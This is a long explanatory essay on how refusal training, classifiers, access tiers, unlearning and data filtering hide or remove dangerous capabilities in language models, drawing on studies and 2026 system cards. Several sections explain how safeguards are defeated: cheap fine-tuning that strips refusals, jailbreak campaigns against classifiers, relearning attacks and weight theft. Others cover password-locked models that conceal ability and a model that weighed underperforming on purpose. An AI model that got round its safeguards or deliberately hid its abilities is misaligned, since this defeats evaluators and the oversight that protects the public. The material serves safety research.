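An armed mechanical fuze generally stays armed. In the missile fuze that Fowler described, a lock holds the moving part in its armed position once the train is aligned. The lock presumably helps the weapon work at its target, but if the weapon lands without exploding, the detonator still has a clear path to the main charge.

The official criteria support a weaker version of Northrop Grumman's claim that an electronic fuze becomes "as safe as the day it left the factory" once it loses power. The fuze may still hold enough energy to fire, and *MIL-STD-1316E* allowed up to 30 minutes for that energy to dissipate after the fuze failed or reached the end of its arming life. The 2012 draft instead required the dissipation time to be as short as practical. It also required a means of dissipation that no single fault or common cause could defeat.

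An in-line fuze can therefore return to an unarmed state, but only if its energy drains away. Someone who finds an unexploded munition cannot easily tell whether the energy has drained. The company's further claim that such fuzes present no unexploded-ordnance problem is overstated, because the main charge remains and a fire can still set it off.

De-arming may also be temporary. The fuze still has its complete explosive train, so restoring the firing energy could arm it again unless something else prevents this. The draft of revision F that Janow presented listed "de-armed" and "sterilized" as separate states, which suggests that losing the firing energy did not count as permanently disabling the fuze.

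## What do refusal training and output classifiers leave inside the model?

A language model that refuses a dangerous request is in much the same state as an in-line fuze that has lost its firing energy. The developer has made the dangerous ability harder to use, normally through some mix of refusal training, classifiers and access rules, but none of these is meant to delete it. Deleting an ability is the goal of a different technique, called unlearning.

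### How refusal training shifts an answer

A model assigns a probability to every possible reply and produces one of them accordingly. Refusal training changes these probabilities. In a common form of post-training, developers score the model's replies and adjust the weights to raise the average score, while penalising the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If the adjustment worked perfectly, each reply would end up with

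new probability = old probability × e^(score/β) ÷ Z,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model without refusal training would answer a dangerous question correctly 60% of the time, answer wrongly 30% of the time and refuse 10% of the time. Developers then train it with refusals scored one point higher than either answer and β set to 0.1. The odds of a refusal rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the correct answer now appears about once in 3,700 attempts. It is still twice as likely as the wrong answer, because the training penalised both equally. This remaining preference for the correct answer is what we would ordinarily call knowing it.

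Real training only approximates the formula. It may also shift the probabilities a lot for one wording of a request and very little for another, which is why jailbreaks are possible.

One set of test results suggests how much ability refusals can conceal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 156 questions about finding errors in laboratory procedures, which PhD scientists wrote from their own unpublished work. GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model, scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment excludes refused questions, as another set of scores in the card does, Astra refused about a quarter of the questions. The higher figure is uncertain because the refused questions may have been harder than the rest, but counting every refusal as a wrong answer would make a model look less able than it is.

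### What a classifier adds

A classifier does not change the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June, two detectors guard that model against misuse in cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told which model answered.

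Anthropic ran these detectors on ExploitBench, a test in which a model receives a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and tries to write code that exploits it. The detectors flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had usually worked on the exploit for some time before being flagged. 10a Labs, an outside tester, found that the detectors responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces of it had appeared.

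Unlike the barrier in a fuze, a classifier has to recognise a dangerous task from the part it has processed so far. This is harder in cybersecurity than in most subjects because attackers and defenders do much of the same work.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic also offers the model behind Fable 5 under a second name, Claude Mythos 5. The system card states that the two have the same weights, and Anthropic's launch post calls them "the same underlying model". Fable 5 is available to the general public, while Mythos 5 went first to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

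Anthropic also tested a third version, called "helpful-only", from which it had removed the training against harmful answers.

| Version | Refusal training | Extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes | On | General public |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Lifted where relevant | Vetted partners |
| Helpful-only, from an earlier stage of training | Removed | Off | Evaluators |

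Mythos 5 still responded harmlessly to 97.1% of a broad set of harmful test prompts, nearly the same as Fable 5's 96.9%. The two products differ on the subjects that the extra classifiers cover.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but perform very differently in cybersecurity. Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit flaws in a version of Firefox, in an environment that lacked some of the browser's usual defences. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 managed 8.8%. The classifiers sent Fable 5's cyber requests to Opus 4.8 so consistently that Anthropic treated Fable 5 as no better than Opus 4.8 at such tasks. A vetted partner using Mythos 5 can therefore succeed about ten times as often as a member of the public who sends the same requests to Fable 5.

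Anthropic wrote that, for biological and chemical weapons, Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still concluded that the model did not meet its threshold for novel weapons, which requires a model to substitute for the scarce experts such work needs. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

One reason for the doubt was a harmless exercise in which six pairs, each a biologist with a language-model expert, used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. Outside graders estimated the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs had 16 hours. Six pairs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the result would be unlikely if the model had lost its knowledge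 of biology.

Much of the other weapons testing used the helpful-only version. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

### How OpenAI divides access to Astra

OpenAI faced the same problem in September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the advanced abilities first, then extend access to more people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

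The public can use Astra to review code for security problems and write repairs. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the model refuses more advanced tasks, such as writing a demonstration exploit for a flaw, and that it scored 100% on ExploitBench without production safeguards. OpenAI suspected that this score was inflated because the model had seen some of the old flaws in training. On an internal version of the benchmark, with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra scored 39%, against 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure is probably the better guide to Astra's skill, most of which the public cannot use.

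Access rules can also affect how the model itself behaves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model learned these additional refusals in training, but whether a user encounters them depends on the account.

This kind of release works only if the ability stays in the model, because a developer who had deleted it could not offer it to a hospital's security team. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the ability intentionally and use safeguards to control who benefits from it.

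### How retraining removes refusals

The evidence that refusals are easy to remove is several years old. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models and tested them on 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the share of requests that it gave fully harmful answers to from 1.8% to 88.8%. This cost less than $0.20 and used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for customers.

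The open-weight model in the study was Meta's seven-billion-weight Llama 2. Ten examples raised its rate from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred raised it to 80%.

Ten examples must have changed the models' willingness to answer rather than their knowledge. Qi and colleagues also found that retraining on ordinary, harmless instructions weakened the refusals, so a customer could damage the safeguard without meaning to. With one such dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

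Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed that larger models were no safer. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, they retrained three sizes of Llama 2 on a single graphics processor for less than $200 per model. The largest, with 70 billion weights, then refused about 1% of harmful requests and kept its general performance.

Both studies measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers would have worked. A useless answer to a dangerous question can still count as harmful, and the models of 2023 knew much less than Mythos 5 or Astra. The studies therefore provide good evidence about the safeguard but little about the danger.

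### Abilities locked behind a password

Another weakness of refusal studies is that nobody knows exactly how much ability a refusing model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to solve problems properly when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because the password revealed the full ability, they could measure how much of it other methods recovered.

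Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, without the password, often restored the full ability. Retraining on one locked skill also brought back others, including some locked with a different password. When the researchers could only grade the model's attempts, training on those grades often worked too, though less reliably.

A locked model is worse than a refusing one in one respect, since it gives a poor answer and no sign that it could do better. An evaluator who saw only the locked behaviour might conclude that the ability was absent. The experiment is limited, though, because the researchers added the lock by fine-tuning, so it is perhaps unsurprising that more fine-tuning removed it. It is harder to say how much effort an evaluator needs before concluding that an ability is missing.

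*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) extended the refusal results to commercial systems. The team fine-tuned models through the services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which by then had moderation systems to catch harmful training data. The resulting models still gave detailed answers to dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI started from the assumption that refusals would be lost, and trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even after this training, gpt-oss remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, which contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

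The 2026 system cards apply the same reasoning to closed models. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some of the biology that matters most, so it also tested a helpful-only version. The released model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35 on predicting how mutations alter a human protein, and they scored 0.42 and 0.45 on predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells. The differences are small and neither version did better on both tests, which suggests that refusal training has little effect on the underlying skill. However, the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and neither version reached OpenAI's provisional thresholds.

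The removal of refusals is not always complete. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only model still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, but did not think this affected its conclusions.

### What hosting adds

If a developer hosts a model and offers no fine-tuning service for it, outsiders can only send it prompts. The developer can layer several safeguards against those prompts and repair any that fail. This is the best reply to the fine-tuning studies, and the 2026 evidence gives it considerable support.

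Refusals have become harder to get past with prompts alone. OpenAI reports that, in its tests with prompts written to defeat its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals at that rate would not be enough on their own, because if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But a hosted model can also have classifiers behind its refusals, and the developer can restrict or ban an account that keeps trying.

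The combined safeguards on Fable 5 did well in most tests. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could break a task into smaller pieces and start again whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker completed 57% of a set of cyber tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. In a public competition against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single fairly simple task, but no universal jailbreak that would unlock most or all cyber tasks. Participants could not automate their attacks heavily or rewind a blocked conversation, so a determined criminal might do better.

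The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a jailbreak within a few hours that drew answers to single cyber questions from Fable 5. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a complete long task. These results were interim, and testing continued after the release. Another testing partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single questions, and none worked. The contrast suggests that the safeguards work much better against attacks their designers have seen than against new ones.

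Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it plans to update them quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. A fuze has to stay safe for years in a warehouse without anyone improving it. A hosted model can use a weaker safeguard if people notice and repair each failure in time, but its safety then depends on those people as well as on the design.

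The protection from layers also multiplies only if they fail independently, as the locks of a fuze must. Suppose refusals let 8.5% of attacks through and a classifier misses 1%. Together they would let through fewer than one in a thousand, provided that attacks that get past the refusals are no more likely than others to get past the classifier. Attackers will look for attacks that defeat both. Anthropic's probe may be especially exposed to this because it reads the activations of the same model that the jailbreak is meant to influence. The second classifier is a separate model, which should help.

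Strict safeguards can also obstruct honest users. Anthropic prioritized coverage over precision so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Access tiers reduce this problem by exempting users the developer trusts, but an attacker could reach the restricted capability by compromising a trusted account, a threat OpenAI includes in its planning.

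A well-guarded hosted model resembles an in-line fuze, whose safety depends on controlling the stimulus, but the developer has that control only while it alone holds the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not believe that such attackers are currently making this a priority. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without the classifiers.

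## Does unlearning remove a capability or hide it?

Stealing the weights of a model like Fable 5 would be much less dangerous if they no longer held the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model lose its knowledge of a chosen subject. If it worked, the protection would be part of the weights and would remain after a theft, unlike classifiers and access rules. The developer needs forget data, which are examples of what the model should lose, and retain data, which are examples of what it should keep.

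### What counts as forgetting

Unlearning usually aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen the forget data. The obvious test is to compare it with a second model trained without that data, but few developers can afford to train a large model twice, so researchers make this comparison on small artificial cases. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) used a benchmark built on 200 invented authors. A reference model that had never seen 1% of them still gave the correct answers about them a probability of about 0.17, presumably because the biographies resemble one another. Complete failure on the forget data is therefore not the goal. It can even be a warning sign, since a model that avoided the right option on every multiple-choice question would almost certainly still know the answers.

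The method in *BLADE* also shows why a test score straight after unlearning proves little. It freezes all the original weights, including those that held the knowledge, and does the unlearning with a small set of added weights, about 0.2% of the total in a model with seven billion. With these additions, the model scored better on average than rival methods at forgetting some things while keeping others. Switching them off restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list as a convenience for developers who need to undo a change.

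In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger gave a stricter definition. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and imagine a world in which the other year is correct. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols, with Y for the correct answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning process,

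I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A model that always replies "I don't know" can still fail this condition, because someone who knows how may be able to extract the year from its weights. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

### How representation misdirection works

The best-known method for removing dangerous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. It works on the model's activations at a chosen layer. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired result, and RMU's loss has two terms:

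L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here, h(x) is the activations that text x produces in the model during unlearning, and h₀(x) is those it produced in the original model. The vector u points in a random direction, c sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and α balances the two terms. E is an average over the forget or retain data.

The forget term is small when any text about the dangerous subject produces activations close to c·u. Later layers then receive something like noise instead of the usual representation of, for example, a sentence about a virus, so they cannot produce a sensible answer. The retain term keeps the activations for all other text unchanged.

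The random direction has to stay fixed. In *Beyond forgetting* (2026), Dang, Nguyen and colleagues explain that two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the developer drew a new one at every step, the pushes would have no common direction, and the activations would stay aligned with those of the original model.

Li and colleagues also introduced the usual test for this work, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to dangerous work in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Guessing gives a score of about 25%. Dang and colleagues tested a close variant of RMU on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. The model's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

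The variant scores at chance, but its design suggests that much of the information remains. Its training target for the forget data was the original activation plus a fixed vector. If training hit that target exactly, subtracting the vector would recover the original activation. Real training only comes close, but a model can clearly score at chance while its activations still carry most of the information.

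### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger devised a test for whether facts remain in a model's weights after unlearning, even if its score has dropped. They chose facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then divided the facts into five parts of 157 questions each, retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The 628 answers in the retraining data reveal almost nothing about the other 157, so a model that gets those right must have kept the answers in its weights.

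Deeb and Roger tested unlearning under the worst case, as engineers do when they test the barrier in a fuze. They assumed that an attacker could retrain the model and measured how much of the unlearned capability returned.

The experiments used the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the forget data while lowering it on the retain data. Unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The main results include only models whose accuracy on the retain questions had fallen by 5% or less, because it is easy to make a model forget biology by damaging its abilities in general.

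Their measure of success for the attacker was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pre-training, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, or about 79% of the way from chance back to the original score. Even after adjusting for guessing, most of the knowledge had survived. Unlearning more aggressively did not solve the problem. In one experiment with RMU, retraining brought back much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten, even after its accuracy on the retain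 questions had dropped to 25%.

The exception was a set of randomly generated birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery of these was below 35% with two of the unlearning methods but stayed high with RMU. Recently added facts may be stored more superficially, which would make them easier to erase. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, such as the one with the invented authors, probably make unlearning look more durable than it is.

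### Relearning results from 2026

Newer methods have produced mostly similar results. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to several models, then gave 11 of the resulting versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same light retraining on 50 documents from the forget data. The table shows the eight versions whose biology score had changed appreciably. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and general knowledge means the parts of MMLU unrelated to the forgotten subjects.

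| Method | General knowledge after unlearning | WMDP biology after unlearning | WMDP biology after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.7 | 69.8 | – |
| RMU | 64.7 | 32.9 | 69.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 61.4 | 26.9 | 68.7 |
| NPO | 62.9 | 52.9 | 69.4 |
| SimNPO | 60.8 | 50.2 | 69.7 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Gradient difference | 24.0 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
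| LoKU+FILA | 25.3 | 23.4 | 24.8 |

NPO, SimNPO and DPO treat the forget data as dispreferred answers. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on that data. LoKU+FILA adds a small set of weights, targets them at the parameters most involved in the forget data, and then trains them.

The five models that still worked after unlearning all returned to within about one percentage point of the original score. Unlearning had left the three that did not recover with retraining no better than chance at answering general questions. A relearning test has to report general ability as well, because a reader who looked only at the last column might take those three for the safest models in the experiment.

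RMU also damaged knowledge it was not meant to remove. Accuracy on a small set of ordinary biology questions fell from 77.5% to 60%, and retraining on the forget data restored it to 77.5%. RMU removed nothing from Qwen3-32B, a larger model, whose biology score was 81.5% before unlearning and 83% afterwards.

Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the weights to each kind of text. Among the eight versions that had not collapsed, those with larger changes on the forget data tended to recover more accuracy in retraining, presumably in part because they had lost more to begin with. Still, a large change in sensitivity evidently does not prove that unlearning removed the capability.

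### Stored knowledge or fast learning?

Quick recovery has two possible explanations. The knowledge may have stayed in the weights, and retraining only made it accessible again. Or unlearning may have removed the knowledge, and the model relearned it quickly because its weights still held a great deal of related biology, much as a Spanish speaker learns Portuguese faster than most people.

The results of Ataee and Triantafillou cannot fully distinguish removing a capability from hiding it, because the retraining documents came from the forget data and could have taught the model something. However, three of the 11 methods had left the biology score almost untouched, and the same 50 documents then raised it by at most 0.7 points. The documents therefore taught the model little that it had not known originally, yet they raised the RMU version's score by 36.5 points. Reteaching lost knowledge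 probably does not explain that gain, because 50 documents are unlikely to cover everything in the benchmark, and it would be a strange coincidence if reteaching took five different models back to almost exactly the original score.

The speed of relearning is weak evidence on its own. Deeb and Roger point out that nobody knows how many training steps a model without the knowledge would need to learn it, so the observed number has no baseline. Some defences also slow fine-tuning without removing any knowledge. Several controls are more informative.

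One test is to retrain the model on material that does not contain the missing knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports this test on a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights. Five unlearning methods had each reduced accuracy on the forget data to zero. Retraining on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers, then brought back some of the target knowledge in most of the models. That knowledge must have still been in the weights, because ordinary instructions could hardly have taught it.

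Another control is to give the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the random birthdays, retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, which confirms that the remaining birthdays can't be inferred from the ones used in retraining.

They also checked that their test works when the knowledge is definitely present. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts remained in the frozen layers even if the model answered incorrectly. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised it to 83% on the others.

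Tang and Khanna made a similar comparison for behaviour in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026). They trained two models to stop asserting things the models otherwise treated as false, for instance when instructed to please the user. The rate of such deception on new questions fell from over 50% to under 3%, but ten steps of retraining could restore most of it. The same retraining produced far less deception on questions the original model had answered honestly, so unlearning had not fully removed the behaviour.

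The evidence strongly suggests that unlearning hides separate facts rather than removing them, but whether it removes skills is an open question. Deeb and Roger concede that their test cannot measure whether a model has lost the ability to program, because nobody can divide programming into parts where learning one does not help with the others. The same is probably true of troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, which may matter more to a weapon-builder than any single fact.

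Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights may not care which explanation is right, since a capability that returns after 50 documents is available to anyone who has them. But the developer needs to know. If the knowledge is still stored, a better unlearning method might remove it. If related knowledge makes the capability easy to relearn, the developer would also have to remove much ordinary biology, which would make the model less useful to everyone.

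### Why the changes come undone

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why retraining works so well. They examined how a model's activations vary from one piece of forget data to another. Most of the variation lies along a few directions, called dominant components, which reflect patterns that many texts share. The rest is spread over many minor components, which reflect details of individual texts.

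Existing methods mainly change the dominant components, and relearning mainly restores them, often by more than 90%. Using a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the share of the change along component k that an attacker reverses:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the amount of variation along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times as much variation as another. By the formula, when the attacker has reversed 90% of the change along the larger component, only about 2% has been reversed along the smaller. Most of the change made by unlearning is therefore along the components where it is easiest to reverse.

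Their remedy is to ignore the dominant components when calculating the unlearning loss, which forces the changes into the minor ones. On its own, this barely helps. In Deeb and Roger's retraining test, applied to WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy rebounded to 54.6% with ordinary RMU and 53.9% with the remedy, compared with 57.6% for the original model.

The remedy helps much more in combination with two other techniques. MLP Breaking makes part of each layer's output as unlike the original as possible, and CIR filters widely shared patterns out of the weight updates. With these two alone, accuracy after retraining was 37.2% on the cybersecurity questions and 29.7% on the biology questions. Adding the remedy lowered the figures to 31.6% and 26.4%, while general knowledge stayed within about half a point of the original. The combination brought biology accuracy close to chance and left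 the model working, which none of the methods in the table above did.

There are reasons not to rely on this remedy yet. The formula implies that an attacker who trains for longer recovers more, although Xiao and colleagues argue separately that retraining on related texts can never reliably rebuild the minor components. The result also depends on the settings, since accuracy on the biology questions rebounded to 36.7% when the remedy removed only two components instead of eight. The main experiments used models with eight or nine billion weights and concentrated on relearning. Xiao and colleagues warn against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee, because knowledge might return by another route, such as a jailbreak.

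### Training against the attacker

A more direct approach, tamper-resistant training, is to train the model to resist retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in 2024. At each step, the developer simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then uses the result to adjust the original weights so that the attack becomes less effective. After many such steps, the model should be hard to retrain for the dangerous purpose.

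The weakness is that the developer has to guess what the attacker will do. Deeb and Roger note that the original work on TAR found it vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common technique that trains only a small number of weights. They tested a related defence, RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's representations of harmful material. When they tried a wide enough range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as by fine-tuning a model without the defence.

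Tang and Khanna added a simulated attacker to one of the simpler methods they compared for removing deception. The model then withstood the simulated ten-step attack, but each training step took ten times as much computation, and the model became worse at using legitimate instructions and other context. These drawbacks might be acceptable for a model that will be published once and never corrected, if real attackers behave like the simulated one, but real attackers have no reason to stop after ten steps.

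### Copying the behaviour into a new network

If retraining restores a capability because the old weights still hold the knowledge, the developer can try to avoid reusing those weights. In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed unlearning a subject and then training another network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, which is called distillation. If the new network starts from random weights, it learns only from those outputs, so knowledge that never appears in them has no obvious way to reach it.

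The UNDO method saves computation by starting instead from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise makes the removal more durable but leaves more for the copy to learn again. In experiments on small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computation.

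Distillation can only remove knowledge that the unlearned model's outputs do not reveal. A network that imitates the full set of probabilities, not just the most likely answer, learns a lot about the model it copies. In the earlier example of refusal training, the right answer stayed twice as likely as the wrong one, and the new network could learn that preference too. The unlearning step therefore has to remove the preference from the outputs, even if the noise or a fresh start removes the knowledge from the weights.

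Removing one subject from a leading model this way would also be very expensive, because it would take 60–80% of the computation of a new training run. A developer who can afford that could consider spending somewhat more to train a model that never sees the material.

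## What happens if the dangerous material is left out of training?

Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data, so the model never learns it and has nothing to unlearn. The developer usually runs a program that scores how closely each document relates to the dangerous subject. Documents that score above a threshold are replaced with other text so that the model still gets the same amount of training. Because the developer must then train a model from scratch, filtering cannot repair an existing model, and most public experiments have used small ones.

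### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each. They wanted a model that lacked the biology knowledge tested by the WMDP benchmark. They trained each one on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific papers and instructions.

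The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the hazardous topics. About nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The second stage used a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, to select which of the flagged documents to remove. Running both stages on all the data would add only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

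The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the later ones. The "weak" filter did the same with the web documents but used both the blocklist and the classifier on the later ones, removing 4.96% of them.

A model that always chose the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the benchmark had to be changed before it could measure ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question text. They also used a version that checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without ever showing it the four options together. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

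| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance when the options were shown. Some of that remaining advantage may come from using ordinary biology to rule out implausible answers, which is a weaker ability than producing the right one. The general scores hardly changed.

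### The cost of wrong labels

A filter's precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous, and its recall is the share of hazardous documents that it removed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites *Deep Ignorance* for a classifier with 44% precision and 98% recall that removed over 8% of the training data. These figures are for the blocklist, not the second-stage classifier.

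The blocklist flagged 34.5 million of the roughly 410 million documents in the web collection. Its precision was 44%, so 15.2 million of the flagged documents were hazardous and 19.3 million were harmless. With a recall of 98%, it missed another 0.3 million hazardous documents, which stayed in the training data.

The real loss of harmless text was probably larger, because precision is lower where hazardous documents are rarer, and they are far rarer on the web than in the test set, where they made up about 36% of documents. O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model judge about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and it classed only about 11% as hazardous. If that sample was typical, the blocklist removed about 3.9 million hazardous documents and 30.6 million harmless ones, or nearly eight harmless documents for each hazardous one. The second stage gives some support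 to this estimate. With the classifier set to remove only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the web documents, about 11% of what the blocklist had flagged.

On the same assumption, the filter missed roughly 70,000 hazardous documents. This figure is less certain because the researchers measured recall mainly on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. A web page that explains the same material in plain words might contain none of the listed terms.

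O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and the general scores suggest that this did their models little harm. A medical researcher might disagree, because the blocklist included "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies" and so must have caught a good deal of ordinary medical text.

Filtering smaller units of text discards less harmless material. If one paragraph of a long article is hazardous, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as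 an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Token filtering still needs good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Developers can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold and removing more text, but in these experiments that also made the models worse at everything else.

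An Anthropic experiment shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large language model that followed written rules was the most accurate on artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second check on a smaller classifier, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

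The smaller classifier worked better alone. At the chosen threshold, it lowered the model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% expected by guessing, so two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained. They left the question of retraining to future work.

### Filtering in released models

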